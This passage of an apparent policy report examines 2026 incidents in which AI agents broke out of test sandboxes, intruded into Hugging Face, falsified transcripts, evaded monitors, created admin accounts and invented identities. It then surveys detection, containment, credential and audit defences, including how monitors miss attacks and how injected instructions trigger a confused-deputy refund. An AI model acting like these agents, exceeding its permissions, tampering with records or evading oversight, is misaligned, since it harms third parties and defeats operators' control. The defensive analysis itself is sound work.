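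The reports also include only incidents that someone noticed. Two of the organisations that Claude attacked did not know until Anthropic told them. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had generally checked only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the tests had run. A developer that never searches its records will find no incidents to disclose, so comparing companies by the number they disclose would favour the careless ones.

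Most of the reports came out after the Hugging Face attack, partly because companies and volunteers had started to look, so their dates don't show that agents suddenly changed in July 2026. The earliest known intrusion by Claude dates from January, and the incidents involving the wiki and the Australian portal date from May and June.

Public databases also introduce errors. The OECD's database has two entries for the wiki episode, both with summaries written by software, and both give the wrong year. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the episode to spring 2024, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) gives a start date of May 2023. Anyone counting entries would count the episode twice.

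Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), another machine-written entry, describes GPT-5.6 Sol deleting users' files and entire databases without consent. Such cases are more relevant to everyday risk than any hacking test, but they are hard to classify without the users' instructions and the agents' transcripts.

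## Detection and containment: what works and what has failed

Operators can detect a misbehaving agent by comparing its behaviour with its past, looking for patterns across agents, watching networks and accounts, or having another model read its work. Even so, most of the incidents in 2026 were discovered late or by luck. Containment limits the harm from whatever these methods miss.

### Comparing an agent with its past

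To detect drift, an operator records how an agent behaves under close supervision, then looks for departures from this baseline. Suppose the expenses agent handles 20 hotel bills above the cap each month. During a supervised trial it files 5% of them without asking, or about one a month. In July it files eight. If its habits had not changed, the probability of eight or more in a month would be about three in a million, so the operator can rule out chance.

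The baseline has to stay fixed. If the operator compares each month only with the previous one, a rise from one bill to two and then to three may never look unusual. Even a clear change doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because the manager may have raised the cap. The operator also has to check whether someone approved the change.

The work may also change, for example when a trade fair pushes up hotel prices. To control for this, the operator can give the agent the same invented bills every month, with its current memory loaded. But the agent may recognise the test. AISI found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report.

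Published defences have gaps against slow threats. Chu sorted attacks and defences into 28 categories by the part of the system they concern and how quickly the attack works. Seven categories had no published defence, although three of those had documented attacks. At least four of the seven involve slow or delayed threats. The survey covers only 18 papers on defences and leaves out unpublished defences that companies use.

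### Looking for patterns across agents

Anderson warns that monitoring agents one at a time can miss harm when several agents each do part of it. An operator therefore has to collect the agents' records in one place to detect collusion. At the engineering firm, this might mean tracking how often the checking agent approves each colleague's claims, how long it spends on them, and which agents write to files that others then read. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe a measure, from a game with hidden traitors, of how consistently the traitors vote together.

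High agreement between agents is weak evidence of collusion by itself, because agents running on the same model often make the same choices without any contact. It is better to compare the agents' decisions when they can communicate with their decisions when they cannot. If the checker approves 96% of claims when it works alone and 99.8% when it can exchange messages with the expenses agent, contact has changed its decisions. The operator can then plant false claims to find out whether the extra approvals are mistakes.

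An operator can also have a model filter or reword the agents' messages, which may remove hidden meanings. But Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt warn that this can distort the agents' work. In one of their examples, a filter drops a detail from a database request, and the agent receives wrong or sensitive data.

### Watching traffic, accounts and computing power

A copy of an agent needs a computer to run on. An operator can therefore check the programs running on its processors against the list of instances the harness started, and investigate any difference. Network monitoring can detect large transfers, scans of other machines and connections to unfamiliar addresses. Account monitoring can detect a new administrator or a program that uses its identity in an unusual way.

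These methods don't require anyone to interpret what an agent writes or why it acts, but they can miss misuse of a permitted route. OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet access, but they got online through an internal service that was allowed to fetch software. A monitor looking only for direct internet connections would have missed them. Operators can also monitor only their own systems. Once a copy of an agent runs on a rented server, the operator may have a record of it leaving but cannot watch what it does next.

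### Keeping records that agents cannot change

A log is more reliable if the harness or a separate machine records each action as it happens and sends the record to storage that the agent has no permission to edit. The need for this became clear when METR discovered that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents in its data had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

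Protected storage preserves any false entries it receives, but a second organisation's records can expose them. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored online. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach, and that its investigation had found the address of one of OpenAI's internal services. The agents would have had to falsify records at both companies to hide the connection.

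Defenders still have to analyse the logs they keep. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure — July 2026* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

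### Using models as monitors

Companies commonly use one model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning, alongside ordinary network monitoring, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A flag from the monitor can trigger an automatic safeguard or human review, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026).

Some monitors check an action before it happens and can block it. Others review transcripts afterwards, which doesn't slow the agent down but can't prevent the first harmful act. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines how AI companies use this second kind, called offline monitoring, on agents that do their internal work.

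### Why most alerts are false

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones each day.

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
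| **Flagged** | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts (0.9%) are real. At five minutes per alert, the company needs about 140 people reviewing for six hours a day. Each reviewer would find a harmful action about once every day and a half, and might well start clicking without reading, as the office manager did. The 5% false-alert rate in METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) would produce about 50,000 false alerts a day at this company, though it may suit laboratory comparisons of monitors.

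Reducing false alerts helps reviewers far more than catching the last few harmful actions. Catching every harmful action would add only ten real alerts. Cutting the false-alert rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false alerts, and one in 12 of the remaining alerts would be real.

A second monitor can reduce the number of alerts that people have to review. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, makes independent mistakes, and reviews only what the first has flagged. It would pass on 81 real alerts and about 100 false ones. People could review those 181 alerts in about 15 hours, and 45% of them would be real. But the company would miss 19 harmful actions instead of 10. If the second monitor made exactly the same mistakes as the first, it would pass on all 10,089 alerts.

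The right setting also depends on how many steps the harm takes. A monitor set to flag fewer actions might catch half of the harmful ones and wrongly flag one harmless action in 10,000. It would produce about 150 alerts, a third of them real. If each detection is independent, an agent that needed five harmful steps would get all of them past this monitor only 3% of the time. That might be enough against a long attack such as the one on Hugging Face, but a single command that deletes a database would get through half the time, so the harness should hold such commands until someone approves them.

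Since the July attack, OpenAI has aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts reach someone at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is practical only if very few alerts count as severe. With 10,089 severe alerts a day, one would arrive about every nine seconds and work would never restart.

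Companies test their monitors with invented transcripts of attacks, but their published results omit important steps. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the flagged ones reach a person after further filtering. In the example above, it would publish the 90 but not the 81. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged themselves, which means little if employees notice only obvious cases.

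### Monitors from another model family

Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family, but notes that this is less common than using a different model from the same family.

Using an outside model as the monitor has drawbacks besides the price of running it. An AI company's own models may be the best available for the job, so an outside monitor could be worse at following what the agent is doing. Using a competitor's model through its online service would also mean sending the competitor confidential transcripts. The company can avoid sharing them by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

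Such a monitor can be inexpensive. *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* describes training Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, to recognise agents that secretly pursue their own aims. The trained model did this better than several small commercial models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model from 2025. It could plausibly serve as a first stage for sorting millions of actions, but the result doesn't show that a small monitor can detect scheming by the strongest agents of late 2026.

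### How monitors perform in tests

OpenAI has tested its defences on records of the July attack. Its commercial coding tool includes a model that reviews risky commands before execution, and in preliminary experiments this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also estimates that the monitor it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Both results benefit from hindsight, since OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like.

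AISI's tests are less encouraging. In one, agents tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the rate for ordinary customers is probably lower.

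The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A stronger sandbox may therefore stop some agents and force the others into complicated actions that are easier to detect.

Reading an agent's reasoning gives a monitor more evidence, but models increasingly don't need to write it down. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

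A monitor's score also depends on the attacks in the test. AISI found that one monitor missed at most 0.5% of harmful actions in standard tests but 23% when researchers prepared the attacks more carefully, according to *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

A monitor can't catch anything in transcripts it never receives. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside test that found several new weaknesses in the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that the system could monitor 99.2% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding tool, but only an estimated 75% to 94% of another large category of agent traffic. If harmful actions are spread evenly through that second category, a monitor that catches 90% of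 the harmful actions it reads would catch between 68% and 85% of the total. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the testers have not checked the fixes.

### Which alarms went off in 2026

In the summer's best-documented incidents, general security tools and a crashed service raised the alarm.

| Date | What raised the alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network | Staff traced it to the hacking test but let the test continue |
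| 5 July | A software service at OpenAI had crashed | Staff rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses they had found |
| About 13 July | Hugging Face's software connected several security warnings | Staff removed the intruders and rebuilt the affected machines |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity at OpenAI | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |
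| 28 July | AISI's network monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network | Staff ended all the runs within an hour |

None of these alarms came from a model reading the agents' reasoning, but neither OpenAI nor AISI was running such a monitor on its tests, so this is not evidence against them. Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security warnings and pick out the important ones.

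Detection is not enough. After the alarm on 27 June, staff understood what the agents were doing but let the test continue. After the crash a week later, the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI is now defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who may halt the work.

The speed of the response also matters. The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

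AISI was partly lucky that the agent used the anonymity network to get around restrictions on GitHub, because this triggered the alert. If the agent had kept to ordinary connections, its activity might have continued for longer. AISI has since introduced monitoring designed for its tests, but hacking tests are difficult to monitor as they run. *Six results from building agent containment* quotes AISI's explanation that both permitted and forbidden behaviour can involve offensive hacking. A monitor may do better by checking the target, since any attack on an address outside the test is forbidden, whatever method the agent uses.

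### What each containment measure does

Before July, OpenAI sandboxed its tests in containers, which typically share the core of the host computer's operating system. It now requires virtual machines for risky work. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, so a flaw inside it is less likely to expose the host.

Restrictions on internet access work only if they cover every service the agent can reach. After the crash on 4 July, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw in the same service. OpenAI later removed the service from that environment. Its riskiest agents are now allowed to use only stored copies of web pages for particular tasks, and have no route to the live internet.

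Separating networks keeps an intruder in one part from reaching the rest. OpenAI now applies one set of network controls around each sandbox and an independent set around the whole group of machines, so an agent would have to defeat both. The second set adds little if both depend on the same software or administrator account.

When an agent has broken in, staff can disconnect the affected machines, wipe them and replace any credentials it may have taken. They also have to clean the machines' shared storage, where some of the agents that attacked OpenAI's own network on 19 July found their keys.

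Shutting down every agent is difficult. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of models the agents used, but on 29 July they found another version of the model still running. The agents were running on OpenAI's own machines and had not copied themselves anywhere else.

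### Stopping an agent that has copies elsewhere

None of these measures is sufficient by itself once an agent has independent copies on other people's machines.

| Measure | What it limits | Effect on a copy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | What an agent can reach from its own environment | None |
| Restricted internet access | Connections to and from the operator's systems | Stops the copy only if it depends on those systems |
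| Separated networks | Spread between parts of a network | Can confine a copy that is still inside one part |
| Isolating a machine | The agent on that machine | None |
| Shutting down the model | Every agent that relies on that running model | Stops the copy unless it has its own weights or can switch to another model |

Copies that have their own weights are the hardest to stop, because no company can cut them off. Guan and colleagues recommend defending against this kind of AI worm by dividing networks more strictly, and by adapting their own experimental worm to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them.

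An operator also has no authority over most of the machines an escaped copy could reach, and would need help from their owners or hosting companies. Containment is therefore much more valuable before the first copy leaves.

### Containment without trust in the model

After its July incident, AISI said that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". It had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Training and instructions are still useful, and OpenAI's preliminary tests suggest that instructions and a commercial harness can make attacks far rarer. But an operator should be able to protect other people's systems even if an agent ignores its instructions.

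The Toronto worm experiment had to follow this principle because the researchers built the worm to break into every machine it could reach. They enforced the network's limits through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines.

Critics of strict containment would object that it makes tests less realistic. A human attacker can download tools and look up newly published weaknesses, so an agent tested without internet access may seem less dangerous than it is. A closed environment may also look artificial, and an agent that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Strict containment can also slow testing. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident and was ready to resume most of its testing only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Companies kept releasing new models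 in the meantime.

A tester can avoid much of this problem by supplying the tools and stored web pages that an agent needs without letting it contact strangers. AISI was already using finely tuned network controls in all its other evaluations. The objection is stronger for agents at work. The expenses agent can't write to suppliers from a sealed environment, and every message it is allowed to send is a possible way out. Its operator can still let it message known suppliers directly and hold messages to anyone else until the manager approves them, but each new supplier then has to wait.

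## Credentials and permissions: what they prove and what they do not

A bank can refuse an agent's request even when the agent's sandbox has failed, if the agent lacks the right credential. Credentials therefore protect services that the agent's operator doesn't control. They work less well against a misaligned or compromised agent that holds a valid credential.

### One payment, from the user to the bank

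*Provable Authority* (2026), a proposal for a payment protocol, describes an agent that pays invoices for Jane at a company called Acme. The process starts with authentication, which *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) defines as confirming an entity's identity. Jane logs in, and the agent uses a secret key to prove that it is the one registered under Acme's name. Authorisation determines what a confirmed identity may do, so a bank may be certain that it is dealing with Acme's agent and still refuse a payment.

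Jane delegates authority to the agent by approving a record of which vendors it may pay, in what currency and how much, including a monthly total. The record forbids the agent to pass its authority on to another agent. These restrictions apply the principle of least privilege, that an agent should have only the access its task requires. The agent never receives unrestricted access to Acme's bank account. At a code repository, least privilege might mean letting an agent propose changes to one project but not approve them.

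When a routine invoice for $3,800 arrives, the agent's main key authorises a temporary key. The agent describes the exact payment and attaches a proof that covers only this request. If the payment is within Jane's limits, the system uses up a one-time authorisation, sends the instruction to the bank and records each step until the money has moved. A $50,000 payment to a new vendor exceeds the agent's authority, so the agent can only forward the proposal to Jane.

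Temporary keys and tokens limit the damage from theft. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) give the example of a token that lasts 15 minutes. A thief who finds it in yesterday's log cannot use it, but a key valid for a year would still work.

Revocation, which means cancelling a permission before it expires, has no effect unless the service checks for cancellations. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) therefore proposes a checkpoint in front of each service that refuses requests whenever its information about cancellations is too old.

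### Giving agents their own identity

Many agents use a person's identity instead of having their own. NIST's *Back to the Future* notes that people commonly give agents their personal or company passwords. If an agent makes a payment with Jane's password, the bank's log shows a payment by Jane, just as it would if she had made it herself. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it.

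*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and colleagues, describes what an agent's identity could contain. Agents are not legal entities, so identity binding links an agent or its actions to a person or organisation that is one. Certification gives assurance about the agent's behaviour and properties. An agent ID holds this information for one instance of an agent. Binding doesn't require publishing the owner's name, so a marketplace could let agents trade under pseudonyms and reveal an owner only in a dispute.

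South and colleagues show how to build much of this from OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. People already use these standards to log in to one service through another, or to let a calendar app read their flight bookings. One token identifies the user and another describes the agent. The user signs a third token, which links the other two and specifies what the agent may do and until when. A hospital's agent could use these tokens to prove to an insurer's agent that it represents the hospital. Without that proof, an impostor could submit false claims.

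The main advantage of this approach is that it doesn't rely on the model to behave well. Suppose a user writes that an agent may work in one project's folders but may not open any financial folders. A model translates this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders, the user corrects and approves the list, and ordinary software enforces it. If someone later tricks the agent, or its goals change, it still cannot open the financial folders. South and colleagues acknowledge that the translation may contain errors the user overlooks.

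With such a system, an investigator can trace a payment to one agent and to the person who authorised it, and the agent's limits cap the loss. Staff can also withdraw one agent's access without interrupting the others, which is much harder if fifty agents share a password.

Standards bodies are still working out the details of agent identity and authorization. On 5 February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports more than 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration as planned. But the NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, still asks on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, for help deciding the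 project's scope and whether a demonstration is the best approach. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US administration's term for AI.) The centre has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has a group working on AI identity. In March the group answered a separate NIST request about agent security, in *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026).

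According to NIST, companies can already issue short-lived tokens that cover only a narrow set of actions. Standards for carrying those limits from one agent to the next are still in development, and work on binding consumers' agents to their owners is at an early stage. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that standards groups mostly treat agents as workloads (running programs) rather than users. A bank can then verify which program is calling, but still needs to link that program to the person it acts for.

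### Valid credentials, bad payments

Jane's agent could pay an approved vendor $3,800 for work that nobody did. Its key would be genuine and the payment within its limits. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) places permissions in a layer of security that governs what an agent can access but not why it acts. Goujon likewise claims only that checking every action limits an agent's reach, and leaves abuse within that limit to later audits.

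An agent that drifts keeps its permissions. The engineering firm's expenses agent still had the same credential after its notes changed and it began filing bills far above the hotel cap. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a cryptographic proof that an agent is running the approved program under the right operator. This would expose someone who substituted different code, but it would catch drift only if the proof also covered the agent's memory. Even then, a change in memory would not necessarily indicate drift, because an agent that learns from its work is supposed to change its memory.

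A compromised agent also keeps its permissions. Darapaneni and colleagues describe three agents that handle complaints for an Indian revenue department. A scanned attachment contains a hidden instruction to refund 5,000 rupees. The first agent includes the instruction in its summary, the second requests the refund, and the third has the tool to pay it. All three agents are genuine. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, where someone tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on their behalf.

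The proposed remedy is to bar agents from passing on permissions they don't hold. The second agent has no right to issue refunds, so it cannot authorise the third to pay one, and the false refund fails. But the rule would also block genuine refunds requested through the second agent. The department would have to authorise those another way, such as by having an official approve each one.

Outsiders can also influence an agent before it signs anything. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) cites measurements showing that text written by a merchant can steer an agent's purchase even though the signed transaction passes the payment protocol's checks. The signature proves that the agent agreed to the purchase but doesn't show what influenced that decision.

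Audit logs may not show that an agent has been compromised. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners warn in their guidance that compromised agents with excessive permissions can approve payments or modify contracts while appearing legitimate in the logs. An investigator can identify the agent that made a payment and the agent's owner, but the owner may have had nothing to do with the fraud.

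### Withdrawing access in time

Someone has to notice a problem before they can revoke an agent's access, and even then the change may take effect too late. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller is another company, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

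A second check just before the purchase would have prevented this, but it would not help with permissions the agent has acquired along the way. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* points out that an agent can gain new access by opening a free account, which would not trigger any spending limit. If the agent buys a service and gets a refund, the credential for the service may still work. An operator therefore has to track an agent's access separately from its spending.

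### Leaked, shared and invented identities

NIST warns that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Anyone who finds an ordinary key or token can use it, because the service checks only that it is valid. OpenAI's test agents, for example, used credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Newer protocols can require the sender to prove that it also holds a secret key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. This helps less if the thief controls the machine that holds both the token and the key.

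Sharing credentials can be as damaging as having them stolen. Many people run an agent on their own computer under their own account, which gives it all their access and makes its actions look like theirs. A service cannot easily tell the agent from the person by watching what it does. *AI Identity* notes that an agent can act differently each time it is given the same prompt, so its behaviour doesn't identify it.

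A genuine account can also be in the name of a person who doesn't exist. In AISI's test, an agent used invented identities of this kind to press a programmer into approving its code. Stronger identity checks would make this harder, but only on sites that require them. Within a company, a false agent might impersonate the one that approves risky actions. Abuadbba and colleagues consider this especially dangerous because approval is the last step before the action.

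Asking a person to approve risky requests is a partial safeguard. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, considers an attacker who triggers 50 requests in 30 minutes. The person would have 36 seconds for each and might soon start approving them without reading.

### Instructions that change along the way

An agent may delegate a task to a second agent, which delegates part of it to a third. Suppose a manager asks the first agent to pay a printer once the brochures have arrived and someone has checked them. The first agent tells the second to pay the printer on delivery, and the second tells the third to pay the printer. All three stay within their spending limits, but the third pays for brochures that nobody has checked.

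Darapaneni and colleagues model a different failure, in which a request grows beyond the original authority. If this happens unchecked with probability ε at each handoff, the probability that the final action is unauthorised after k handoffs is 1 − (1 − ε)^k. When ε is 8%, this probability is 22% after three handoffs and 49% after eight. A check at each handoff that catches 95% of these expansions reduces the eight-handoff figure to 3.2%, and a further check that stops 90% of the remaining unauthorised final actions reduces it to 0.3%.

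The percentages are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that handoffs fail independently, although one attacker who controls the original input could make them fail together. Darapaneni and colleagues also include agents that reinterpret the goal without exceeding their permissions, as in the printer example. In the calculation, this has happened in 34% of tasks after eight handoffs. Neither check reduces that figure, but shortening the chain reduces both kinds of failure.

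An agent can also exploit permissions it does not hold. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning by Li and colleagues that a compromised agent could reach tools it is not allowed to use by delegating a task to an agent that has them. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent reply with an exact list of the data it intends to use, such as two columns of one table, and wait for the user or the first agent to approve it. This protects against a compromised first agent only if the user gives the approval.

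### Two agents that split an order

Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of two purchasing agents that learn to split a budget so that neither exceeds its own limit. Suppose a firm lets each agent order up to 10,000 euros of goods from a supplier without a manager's approval. The agents need equipment costing 16,000 euros. Each orders half, for 8,000 euros, so the manager reviews neither order.

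*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. Checking each agent more often would not stop the firm's five agents from overdrawing their shared account, and it would not help here either.

The firm can instead apply a single limit of 10,000 euros to both agents' orders from that supplier. The first order leaves 2,000 euros, so the second needs the manager's approval. Or it can give each agent a fixed share of 5,000 euros, in which case both orders need approval. Fixed shares don't require a common ledger, but one agent cannot use what the other leaves unspent.

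The ledger has to handle simultaneous requests correctly. In *Provable Authority*, Jane's agent proposes two payments of $4,000 at once, when only $5,000 of its monthly allowance remains. If the system checked both against the same balance before deducting either, it would approve $8,000. It therefore has to reserve the money for one payment before it checks the other.

A shared limit works whether or not the agents have conspired. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes fifty purchasing agents that can each place orders of up to $50,000, at a company willing to risk $250,000 a day. When all fifty react to the same event, their orders total about $600,000, 2.4 times the company's limit, even though each agent stays within its own. A shared ledger keeps the total within $250,000. The ledger must calculate the cost of each order itself, because a compromised tool could misreport it. A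 single agent can cause the same problem. In *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), three $90 purchases each fall below a $100 approval threshold but together exceed a daily limit of $250.

The repair works because the harm is a sum of money and the ledger records every part of it. Agents could get around a limit on one supplier by splitting the order between two, unless the firm also limits the total. Other forms of collusion don't involve spending. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) contrasts two proposals between competing shop agents. In one, the agents would share an order for 500 drinks to cut the price of each from $1.80 to $1.45, which is ordinary cooperation. In the other, both would charge at least $3.00 for a Coke, which is collusion. A spending ledger would record the harmless order but not the price-fixing.

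Agents can also combine permissions. If one may read customer files and another may send email, together they can send the files to an outsider, which neither could do alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) defines a test for groups in which one agent can influence another and their permissions could be combined in this way. An operator could use it to find dangerous groups before deployment, then block their communication or remove a permission. But the test detects opportunities for collusion, so it also flags agents that would never collude. It also would not prevent the Coke agreement, because each agent already has permission to set its own prices.

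Collusion is even harder to detect when the agents belong to different companies. *AESP* acknowledges that if a buyer's agent and a seller's agent are both compromised, they can agree on deals that break their owners' policies. Its checks apply to one agent at a time, and it leaves detecting such deals to other systems. A shared ledger would require the two companies to show each other their accounts, and an inflated price might still be within the buyer's limit.

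### Copies that need no permission to run

A copy of an AI agent with its own weights and hardware can keep running after its operator has cancelled every credential. It loses access to the operator's bank account and code repositories, which may prevent the most serious harm, but it can still plan, write software and contact any service that doesn't require a credential.

A copied agent could try to get new credentials by stealing them or opening free accounts. Agent IDs would help if enough services required them, since a copy without a verified owner could use few of those services. But a copy could pretend to be a person, and a site that accepts anonymous people would have no reason to ask for its ID. South and colleagues suggest that some sites could require proof that a visitor is a person or represents one. Such a rule protects only the sites that adopt it, and a copy with a stolen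 identity might still get in.

### How often agents misuse access

The 2026 incidents show that agents sometimes use access nobody gave them, but not how often. Anthropic has disclosed another case, in which Claude Mythos 5.1 exploited a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment during testing by an outside partner. The company rated the incident low in severity. One case cannot establish a rate, and exploiting a flaw is different from misusing a credential. To measure misuse, a tester could leave credentials within an agent's reach and count how often it used them without permission.

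Evidence on how often agents hold more permissions than they need is no better. Hatami and colleagues list credentials with excessive privileges among the key risks of connecting agents to tools, and NIST calls password-sharing common, but neither gives a rate. An operator can measure the problem in its own systems by comparing the permissions an agent holds with those it has used. If the expenses agent can open twelve folders and has opened three in the past six months, its access to the other nine needs a justification. This comparison would flag access to the payroll folder only if the agent had not opened it.

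## Compliance: what instructions, audits and laws can assure

Credentials limit what an agent can access, but they don't stop it from misusing that access. To guard against misuse, companies and governments rely on rules and on evidence that people and agents follow them. The engineering firm tells its expenses agent to send bank details only through a secure portal. The model's developer publishes a safety framework that describes the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Outside auditors assess the developer's claims, and laws may require it to report incidents to an authority.

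Only the instructions are directed at the agent. Audits and laws act on people, who have money, jobs and reputations to lose. Audits and laws therefore protect against a misaligned agent only by making those people more careful.

### The case for rules

Every technical safeguard depends on someone deciding to use it. OpenAI had software that monitored agents' reasoning, but did not run it on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A rule can require the use of a safeguard, make a named person responsible for it and require a record for investigators.

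Preparing for an audit can also uncover problems. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across the fourth break-in by its models, which its first search had missed, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Even an agent's instructions serve as a record. OpenAI had instructed its test agents not to break in by any other route, so investigators could establish that the agents had knowingly gone beyond their task. AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, which made the agents' conduct harder to judge.

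Publishing reports gives a company an occasion to disclose failures that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors' conversations went unfiltered from May 2025 to April 2026, which the public learned from Anthropic's own risk report. The case also shows how little a written safeguard can assure, since the gap lasted eleven months.

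### Replication as a threshold

In its framework, a company typically promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Self-replication once had a more important place in both than it does now.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, for models that could replicate autonomously. In October 2024 the company replaced this requirement with a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would not have to apply them at once. The revised policy described this level of autonomy as a stage on the way to more dangerous abilities, such as earning money to run copies that are hard to shut down. Air and colleagues note that the third version, from 2026, removed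 replication from the ASL-3 thresholds.

OpenAI's 2023 framework covered replication under "model autonomy", one of the categories that could hold up a release. The second version, from April 2025, moved it to a research category, which cannot hold up a release. OpenAI said it would track a capability only if the harm was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Research categories cover capabilities that may lead to severe harm but don't yet meet those criteria.

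Both changes can be reasonably defended. Copying does little damage by itself, and METR had also given rogue replication a lower priority. A company might learn more by watching for hacking skill or the ability to automate AI research. But a threshold obliges someone to measure the capability and decide what to do about it. The companies loosened that obligation just as working copies went from rare to common in Palisade's experiment.

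Companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they choose. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to safety measures that had cost the company money, including its support for California's AI law. His reply is evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts costs voluntarily, but outsiders cannot rely on a promise that the company may withdraw under commercial pressure.

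### METR's assessment of four companies

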